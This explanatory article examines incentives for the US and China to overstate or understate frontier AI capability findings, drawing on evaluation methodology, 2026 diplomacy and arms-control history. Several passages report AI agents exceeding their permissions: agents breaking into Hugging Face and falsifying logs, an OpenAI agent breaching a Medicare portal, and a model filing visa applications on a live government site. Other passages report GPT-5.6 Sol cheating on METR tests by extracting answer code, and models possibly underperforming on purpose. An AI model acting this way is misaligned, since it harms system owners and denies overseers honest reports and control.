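# Incentives for rival states to misreport their frontier AI capability findings

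## What a capability finding is and what Washington and Beijing have agreed to exchange

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China. The two governments have discussed the dangers of these systems on and off since 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such an exchange is vulnerable to misreporting, as in arms control, because each government can learn far more about its own country's systems than about its rival's, and each may gain by making its own look stronger or weaker than they are. A government may exaggerate to deter the other side or bargain from strength, or understate to avoid alarm, export controls or a faster race. No state is publicly known to have been caught misreporting AI findings to a rival, so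 the study of the problem relies on theory, the history of arms control, laboratory experiments, and how governments and companies reported on the same models in 2025 and 2026.

### Models, tests and findings

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether its developer has released it or keeps it in-house. An evaluation is a structured test in which the tester sets the model tasks, records what it does and scores the outcome. The tasks may be to answer exam questions, fix software bugs or break into a computer network inside a sealed environment. A capability finding is a stated result about what the model can do. It can be a score, a judgement that the model has crossed a danger threshold, or a report of something the model did outside any test.

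Developers run most evaluations of unreleased models because they hold the models. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test frontier models, often by agreement with the developers. In China, several institutions do this work, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. In its guidance for evaluators, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) also lists third-party testers and independent researchers as evaluators. It asks every evaluator to disclose its relationship with the developer, because readers need to know whose interests could have influenced a result.

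In an example from the same guidance, a model answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. That score describes one run on one set of questions, but readers usually want to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if the tester repeated the exercise with similar questions, is 74% to 89%. If a second model scores 87 on the same set, the two intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to call the second model better. ISED therefore wants a score to be reported with the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, and the known sources of error. A change in test conditions alone can change the score.

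A threshold finding is a judgment, based on evidence of this sort, about whether a model has reached a predefined level of capability. Several developers have set in advance the levels at which they will add safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached the "High" level for biological risk. The company said at the time that it was acting out of caution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Two honest evaluators with the same scores could have disagreed about whether the agent had reached the "High" level.

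### Four things a state could share

A government can choose what to tell a rival about AI capability, and that choice affects how far the rival can rely on the information.

A state could share test methods, such as task designs, scoring rules and ways to get a model's best performance. The receiver can try a method on its own models to see whether it works, so the sender has little room to deceive. Sharing methods also reveals little about the sender's systems, although a detailed test for weapons knowledge or hacking skill can help an attacker.

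By contrast, the receiver of a test score for an unreleased model cannot examine the model, so the score's value depends almost entirely on the sender's honesty and competence.

A judgement that a model has crossed a threshold condenses the results further. "This model can substantially help a novice build a biological weapon" is more useful to a minister than a table of scores, but it is meaningless unless both sides set the threshold at the same level.

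Finally, incident alerts are messages that something has gone wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into systems it had no permission to enter. Their main purpose is to stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they also reveal information about capabilities. According to VOA, citing Reuters, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that sent an accurate alert about such an event would show its rival what its companies' agents can do.

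### The talks from 2023 to November 2026

The Los Angeles Times reported that the first high-level exchange on AI dangers took place in 2023 at Woodside, California, where Xi Jinping appeared serious about an emergency channel. Officials followed up in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing sees as a way to hold China back. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seems to have viewed the talks as one pillar of a steadier overall relationship, while Washington may have come with a narrower agenda of national security and technology governance.

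In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of a later round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

The Los Angeles Times traces the revival in the spring of 2026 to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. After Donald Trump's visit in May, Beijing confirmed that a formal dialogue would follow, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. Officials first met informally on the margins of G20 gatherings. At one of these,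 in Chapel Hill, both countries signed the "Carolina Principles" for emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer (Caixin, *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The security council and the foreign ministries had the lead in 2024, but the officials who discuss AI risk in 2026 also negotiate tariffs, so whatever they tell each other about capability reaches people who have other interests to bargain over.

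Five days later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents made the arrangement regular. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council's text says "AI" and "in" November.

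On 10 November Bessent went further, saying that the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

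Bessent also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the summit included that agreement, so for now it is known only from one side's oral account.

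Whether a formal session has taken place depends on whether the New York exchange counts. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which makes New York the first. Yet when a reporter asked on 8 October when the newly created mechanism would hold its first meeting, the Chinese Foreign Ministry gave no date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The two sides later settled on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as upcoming. The G20 leaders' summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in the year, was not until mid-December, so it had added nothing to these terms. Reuters expected the unfinished business there to be tariff cuts and the trade truce.

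### Which of the four the governments have agreed to exchange

Incident alerts are the only exchange both governments have agreed to in writing, and the main terms are missing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The terms were still unsettled in November, when an investor quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP explainer in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

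People close to the Chinese negotiators seem to see the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, described their aims for November in a piece republished as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They wanted to settle which events a side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. The last item is striking because a penalty for failing to report requires some way of finding out that an incident occurred.

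Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as a model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such channels last when meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow.

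The evidence for an agreement to exchange test methods is weaker. Bessent said he expected such an exchange, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit in Global Times contains no equivalent statement. On thresholds, the Yuyuan Tantian piece lists a common grading of AI risks as the first item on the November agenda, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. Even with a shared scale, each government could withhold where its own models fall on it. Experts who spoke to VOA hoped for an initial exchange of each side's assessment of AI risks, but neither government has signed an agreement to do this.

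The published terms do not oblige either government to hand over test scores, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead. The first real opportunity to misreport will therefore probably come with an incident, when a government decides whether to alert the other and how capable to make the system sound. Until the dialogue grows to include scores and threshold judgements, these are more likely to reach the other side through public statements or as examples in a discussion of methods.

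### Private information and misreporting

Private information is what one party to an exchange knows and the other cannot observe. For a government, it can include the scores of unreleased models, the number of attempts and the computing budget behind each score, laboratory accidents, and the existence of secret models. Published models are far less private, since a rival can often test them directly.

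A state misreports when it presents or withholds a finding in order to leave the other side with a belief about capability that the state has reason to think is false. This includes both overstatement and understatement, but not honest error. An official who passes on a company's inflated figure in good faith, for example, has not misreported.

The crudest form of misreporting is a false figure, such as a state reporting that its model solved 60 of 100 tasks when it solved 83. Anyone who later obtains the model or the test records can detect the lie.

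A selectively reported figure avoids that danger because it is a real result. Suppose a model can solve 83% of tasks of a certain kind, and its testers run it on twenty different sets of 100 such tasks. By chance alone, the lowest of the twenty scores will be about 76% on average. A state that wants to look weaker can report only that score, or only the highest if it wants to look stronger.

A state can distort a capability finding before there is any score to report, by deliberately choosing a weak test. ISED distinguishes tests that give a model a single trial from tests that put the same question in hundreds of different ways, as a determined criminal might. A state that tests for a dangerous skill with a single trial can report both the method and the score accurately and still give far too low an estimate of what the model would do for a hostile user. The state may even avoid learning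 the true figure, which makes a later denial easier.

The remaining form of misreporting is silence, about an incident or a whole model. Americans often suspect China of this. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that some American specialists wonder whether Beijing's stated focus on practical applications is cover for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains". The newspaper adds that most insiders take Beijing's guidance to its companies at face value, and no public evidence supports the suspicion. That suspicion is still hard to dispel, because states can have good reasons for saying little. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions, the techniques that broke a model's safeguards, and part of each question set, so that developers cannot train on it. A rival would need the same materials to check a score, and a state with something to hide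 can cite ISED's advice to justify withholding them.

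## How a test result is shaped before it reaches a rival

A developer and its government both shape a finding about a frontier model before a rival government hears of it. The developer chooses a version of the model and a set of tasks, tries to get the model to perform well, and scores the attempts. It then summarises the results, and some form of the summary reaches its own government, whose officials decide what to tell the rival. Honest people can choose differently at each of these steps, so a state that wants to look stronger or weaker can often do so by picking among defensible choices, without inventing any numbers.

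### The model and the tasks

Developers usually keep more than one version of a model. The version they sell has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so it tends to do worse on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge than an internal version without them. When the nonprofit research group METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, OpenAI supplied both the final version and one it called "railfree". A government will understate what the developer's staff or a thief could do with the model if it reports only on the public version, and will overstate what is in general use if it reports on an experimental one.

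The choice of tasks can raise or lower a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, but scored 13.3% on the games that anyone can play online.

Which risk area a government chooses to report on can matter more than which tasks it chooses within that area. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below "High" in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. A government could accurately report that the model had crossed a danger threshold, or that it had stayed below one, depending on which area it mentioned.

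### Getting the best out of the model

Elicitation means getting a model to perform its best on a test, through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. Poor elicitation lowers the score, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell a badly tested model from a weak one.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples from developers' reports. On one group of AI research tasks, a model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests after scoring 0.51 in METR's, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the result on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, so they show how much a score can change but not how much it usually does.

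Elicitation also includes the number of attempts a model is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A state could report the 10% figure, which applies to a user who gets one try, or the 65% figure, which applies to a user who can try ten times and recognise a success.

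A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, carries information from one step to the next and relays the model's actions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

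Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower one $26,000, so a bigger budget does not explain the difference. ARC Prize publishes both because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. The settings within a harness also affect the score. With the Standard harness and low reasoning effort, Astra scored only 17.5%.

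OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in July, when it turned on two settings and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Its reasoning was sound because OpenAI's products run with those settings on, but the recommendation also favoured its model.

A model may itself perform below its ability when tested, which would give even a careful developer a score that is too low.

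### Deciding what counts as a success

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time, not how long the model can run. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

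| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. How cheating is counted changes the model's apparent rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

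A government that wanted to play down the model could cite 11.3 hours and correctly add that the tester's standard method produced it, while one that wanted to impress could cite 270 hours as an independent tester's highest estimate. Both statements would be true, but either would be misreporting if the government left out METR's warning in order to mislead. A government could likewise choose between 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra. A rival could catch this selective reporting for these two models because METR and ARC Prize published their full ranges, but not for an unreleased model whose test records only the reporting government holds.

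Cheating does not usually distort scores this much. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, searched the centre's past test logs and found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of logs on an internal hacking test, and in 0.3% or less on two public benchmarks. METR's range was so wide partly because, after discarding the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

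### The developer's summary

Most officials read the developer's account of a test and few read the logs, so caveats are easily lost. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's 99.9% score but omits its 62.7% on the Standard harness. Many outlets then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose about eightfold from one model to the next, whereas the mismatched figures imply a rise of almost thirteenfold. An official who prepared a briefing from the same announcement could make the same mistake in good faith, and the rival would receive the inflated comparison as a government's considered view.

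Developers have more discretion over threshold judgements than over scores. Stein-Perlman found that companies mostly do not explain how they reach a judgement from their test results. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold, but did not say what result would have put them over it.

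Outside testers reduce this discretion but do not remove it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its text before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It also says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What developers must tell their own governments

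In the United States, most of what the federal government learns about unreleased models depends on the companies' cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Bills in Congress would require incident reports and pre-release tests, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American rules from November 2026.

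Three U.S. states, California, New York and Illinois, have gone further and passed laws on safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Neither law guarantees that a report will quickly reach the federal officials who talk to Beijing.

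In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

On paper, the European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in Europe.

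China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to complete a security assessment and a filing if they can sway opinion. The measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they let a developer keep a strong model in-house without describing it to the authorities. Beijing may still learn about such models, since it can question its companies informally.

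Where reporting is voluntary or the terms are vague, a developer's interests affect what it tells the government. It has a reason to present its models as far ahead if it wants defence contracts or official help against foreign competitors, and a reason to present them as less dangerous if it fears delay. Some proposed laws would strengthen the incentive to understate danger. Under the bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November, the National Security Agency would review a model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to act on the agency's recommendations before release.

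Developers are also trying to shape the rules. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft law that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. The draft would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and would let the government seek to block a model only if it could foreseeably and soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A company under that law would have a reason to judge that its model falls just below that threshold, although the draft is not evidence that any company has done this.

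### The Medicare portal

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, set out in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show how long bad news can take to reach a government. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

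The company discovered the breach only later, while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there began to assess the message the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, three months after it happened.

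During those months, an Australian minister could have told another government in good faith that no AI agent was known to have broken into a federal system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's monitoring had not caught the intrusion and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

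Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and the company had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary actions. These reasons for the delay are believable, but a company that hoped to keep the breach quiet could have given the same ones.

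Australia was the victim's government, not the developer's, but the US government also relies on developers to report such incidents, even when its own systems are involved. Hoefer describes how a model Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

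OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties at once, even when it does not fully understand what happened. It told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would need this faster notice, but first accounts are more likely to be wrong.

### Why a wrong report does not prove a lie

Officials in the reporting government make the final decisions about which figure to pass on, how many caveats to keep, how to translate a company's threshold into terms the rival uses, and when to send the message. Some may want to mislead, while others may be repeating the only number they have.

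A rival may later learn that a model was much stronger than the report suggested. The sender may have lied, or the developer may have tested a restricted version, allowed only one attempt at each task, used a poor harness or told its government late. The rival can check some reports against other evidence, as CAISI does when it runs its own tests on published Chinese models, but it cannot tell from a corrected figure why the first one was wrong.

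Suppose that 10 of 100 reports are deliberate distortions, all badly wrong, and that 20% of the 90 honest reports are also badly wrong because of the choices and delays described above. The receiver will then find 28 bad reports, 10 of them lies and 18 honest errors. If it punishes every bad report, it will punish an honest sender almost two times out of three. Governments that expect this will report less, and will wait until they are certain before they send an incident alert.

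If the receiver excuses every error within the range that honest testers produce, a dishonest state can report any figure in that range without being challenged. For GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the top of the range is about 24 times the bottom.

The two governments could narrow the range if they agreed in advance on the model version, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could be a first step. If such an agreement cut the share of honest reports that are bad from 20% to 2% in the example, about 85% of the bad reports would be lies, and the receiver would have much better grounds for punishing them. The receiver would still need proof that the sender had run the test as agreed.

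## Why a state would overstate its capabilities

Governments exaggerate their strength when they expect a rival to concede more to a strong opponent than to a weak one. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of this motive in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he sought to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. The same reasoning applies to disputes short of war, such as one over export controls on AI chips.

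### Fearon's argument

Fearon imagines two countries dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

No such deal exists if the two countries disagree enough about their relative strength. If each is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information would not disagree in this way, so each must know something the other does not, such as how good its army is. They could avoid the war by telling each other what they know, but each has a reason to lie because it also wants the larger share.

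Suppose that country A can name its terms, and country B can only accept them or fight. If B knows that the odds of winning are even, A can demand almost $70, because B will settle for anything above $30. If A persuades B that A would win 70% of the time, B values fighting at only $10, so A can demand almost $90, about $20 more than without the exaggeration. But if B sees through it, B fights, and A ends up with $30 on average instead of $70. With these numbers, bluffing pays on average only if B is more than two-thirds likely to believe it.

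If B is rational, it knows that A has this motive and discounts what A says. In Fearon's model of this problem, one country can announce how hard it would resist before a second country decides how much to seize. Whether the first country is weak or strong, it would make whichever announcement led to the smallest seizure. If the first country gives up nothing by making the announcement, the second therefore can't learn anything from it, and the risk of war is the same as if the first had stayed silent.

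Even honest governments may not be believed. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had been almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that the Japanese could not simply have announced how good their forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. A government with an exceptionally strong unreleased AI model would face the same disbelief.

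### What a rival would have to believe and do

Overstating a capability finding helps a state only if someone believes the finding and then acts as the state hoped. The number of steps this takes depends on what the state wants.

Of the motives for overstating a capability, deterrence requires the rival to believe the most. Suppose Beijing told Washington that an unreleased Chinese model could break into well-defended computer networks, hoping to discourage American sabotage of Chinese laboratories. To be deterred, American officials would have to believe the test result and three further claims that even a genuine result would not support: that Chinese forces could use the model in a real operation, that they would use it in response to sabotage, and that the damage would outweigh whatever the sabotage achieved.

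The claim could also make the laboratory a more attractive target. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The essay gives more weight to another of Fearon's explanations for war, that a state cannot commit to keeping a bargain once it becomes stronger. By that reasoning, a government that falsely claimed to be close to superintelligence might provoke the attack it wanted to deter.

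A state bargaining over controls may overstate its capabilities to change what its rival thinks a deal is worth. Chinese negotiators raised export controls at Geneva in 2024. If they could convince Washington that Chinese developers had almost caught up despite the controls, some American officials might decide that the restrictions were achieving little and trade them for something else. Washington also has a reason to exaggerate its lead, because if Beijing thought it had no hope of catching up, it might accept limits on the most dangerous systems sooner or offer more for access to American chips.

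A state may also overstate its capabilities to impress other countries and foreign customers. A government deciding whose chips, data centres and technical standards to rely on for ten years has to go partly by reputation, because many of the models it will depend on do not exist yet. Exaggeration has little effect on a company choosing a chatbot, which can try several and compare them.

A state may also overstate its capabilities for a domestic audience. Ministers who have spent heavily on AI want to show results, as do developers seeking defence contracts. But an agency that wants a bigger budget may do better by exaggerating the rival's strength than its own country's. Foreign governments also hear these claims and cannot easily tell which audience they were meant for.

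### Soviet missiles, 1957–1961

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Both achievements were real, but Soviet leaders then gave the false impression that they were producing and deploying the missile in large numbers, as Bird and Bird describe in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the period. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles".

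Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes a talking paper on how the official American estimates changed.

| Estimate issued | Soviet ICBM force | Date the estimate referred to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
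| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |

The 1960 forecast was about 6 to 20 times the number of launchers that analysts credited to the Soviet Union in September 1961, and they later decided that even the 1961 estimate was somewhat high.

Two new sources of evidence corrected the error. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel passing secrets to the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, returned its first usable pictures in August 1960, and by summer 1961 its photographs indicated that suspected launch sites were either not launch sites or barely under construction. The first Soviet ICBM needed so much supporting equipment that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one location.

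It is unclear how much Khrushchev contributed to the overestimate. The CIA talking paper attributes it mainly to thin evidence and lists his statements as only one influence among several. American intelligence could not monitor most of the places where missiles might be, and analysts decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. A second CIA history, which Bird and Bird reprint, suggests that Khrushchev's boasts affected the analysis. In the winter of 1958–59 the responsible branch had found only limited new evidence on the ICBM programme, yet by June 1959 its analysts were treating mass production as a fact.

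Some Americans also gained from a large Soviet threat. In the 1960 estimate, the US Air Force predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted about 50. Bird and Bird note that the highest figures came from the service most likely to benefit from them, but also that the services held their positions privately as well as publicly. The Air Force's prediction was far too high, and it had a motive to overestimate, but that does not show that its analysts were lying.

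Khrushchev's missile claims probably did not win him concessions over Berlin, if that was his aim. He had given the West six months to accept a one-sided peace treaty for Germany, but his campaign faded in the first half of 1959 because the NATO allies held together, even though American analysts believed his claims at the time. Meanwhile, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and it was ahead in deployed ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. The boasts were only part of the reason for this build-up, since Washington was also reacting to Sputnik and the missile tests.

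### Iraq before 2003

Khrushchev made false claims, but a state can also look stronger than it is by refusing to correct a rival's mistake. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led Iraq Survey Group, under Charles Duelfer, investigated Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical arms. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the group's report, concluded that Iraq had lost essentially all of its WMD capability in 1991. Saddam wanted to rebuild it once United Nations sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s, and that WMD had deterred the US-led coalition from going beyond freeing Kuwait in 1991.

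According to RFE/RL, Duelfer's inspectors found that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about whether he still had weapons of mass destruction, mainly to deter Iran and not to threaten the United States. Until late 2002, many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether Iraq had them. PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer, a former UN weapons inspector, had expected to find more than his team did.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models why such a policy can be rational. A small power without advanced weapons decides whether to pay for a programme to develop them, which might fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. Some big powers would never attack and some always would, but an "opportunistic" one attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed.

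For example, an opportunistic power might gain 2 from attacking a small power, lose 12 if the small power turned out to be armed, and lose 2 by leaving an armed small power alone. If *q* is the probability that the small power is armed, attacking is worth 2 − 12*q* and holding back is worth −2*q*. Holding back is better when *q* is above 20%, so the small power can deter an attack without convincing its rival that it has the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt".

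If inspections removed the doubt, an unarmed small power would be exposed to attack and would have a strong reason to arm. Ambiguity can therefore substitute for weapons, and in some versions of the model it leaves both countries better off. An armed small power may also refuse inspections, because the big power could take proof of an arsenal as a sign that the small power's leader is a "crazy" type who might share weapons with terrorists. But ambiguity sometimes leads the big power to attack a country that it would have left alone had it known the truth.

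The model fits what the Iraq Survey Group found but does not prove what Saddam was thinking. The group relied heavily on interviews with detained officials who feared prosecution, and it warned that many had shifted blame or repeated things the interviewers already knew. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) offers a different explanation, that further disclosures were unlikely to end the sanctions, continued denial would not end them either, and Saddam's government had trouble controlling its own subordinates. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* describes scientists so afraid of Saddam that they kept telling him the next wonder weapon was almost ready. If so, some of the overstatement may have started with his scientists and misled him as well.

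Whatever Saddam intended, he had two enemies who would react to the same uncertainty in opposite ways. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing one adversary that attacks if the country looks weak and another that attacks first if it seems to be growing strong. Whether ambiguity is the best policy depends on how aggressive each adversary is and how good its intelligence is. Ambiguity may have deterred Iran, but Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from acquiring the nuclear weapons that Washington suspected it was seeking.

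A state with a weak AI programme could practise deterrence by doubt by saying nothing about its unreleased models. Some Americans already wonder whether China has a secret programme, although no public evidence shows that Beijing encourages this doubt. The comparison with secret chemical weapons is imperfect, because those weapons would work on the day of an attack, whereas a secret model would first have to be made ready for military use.

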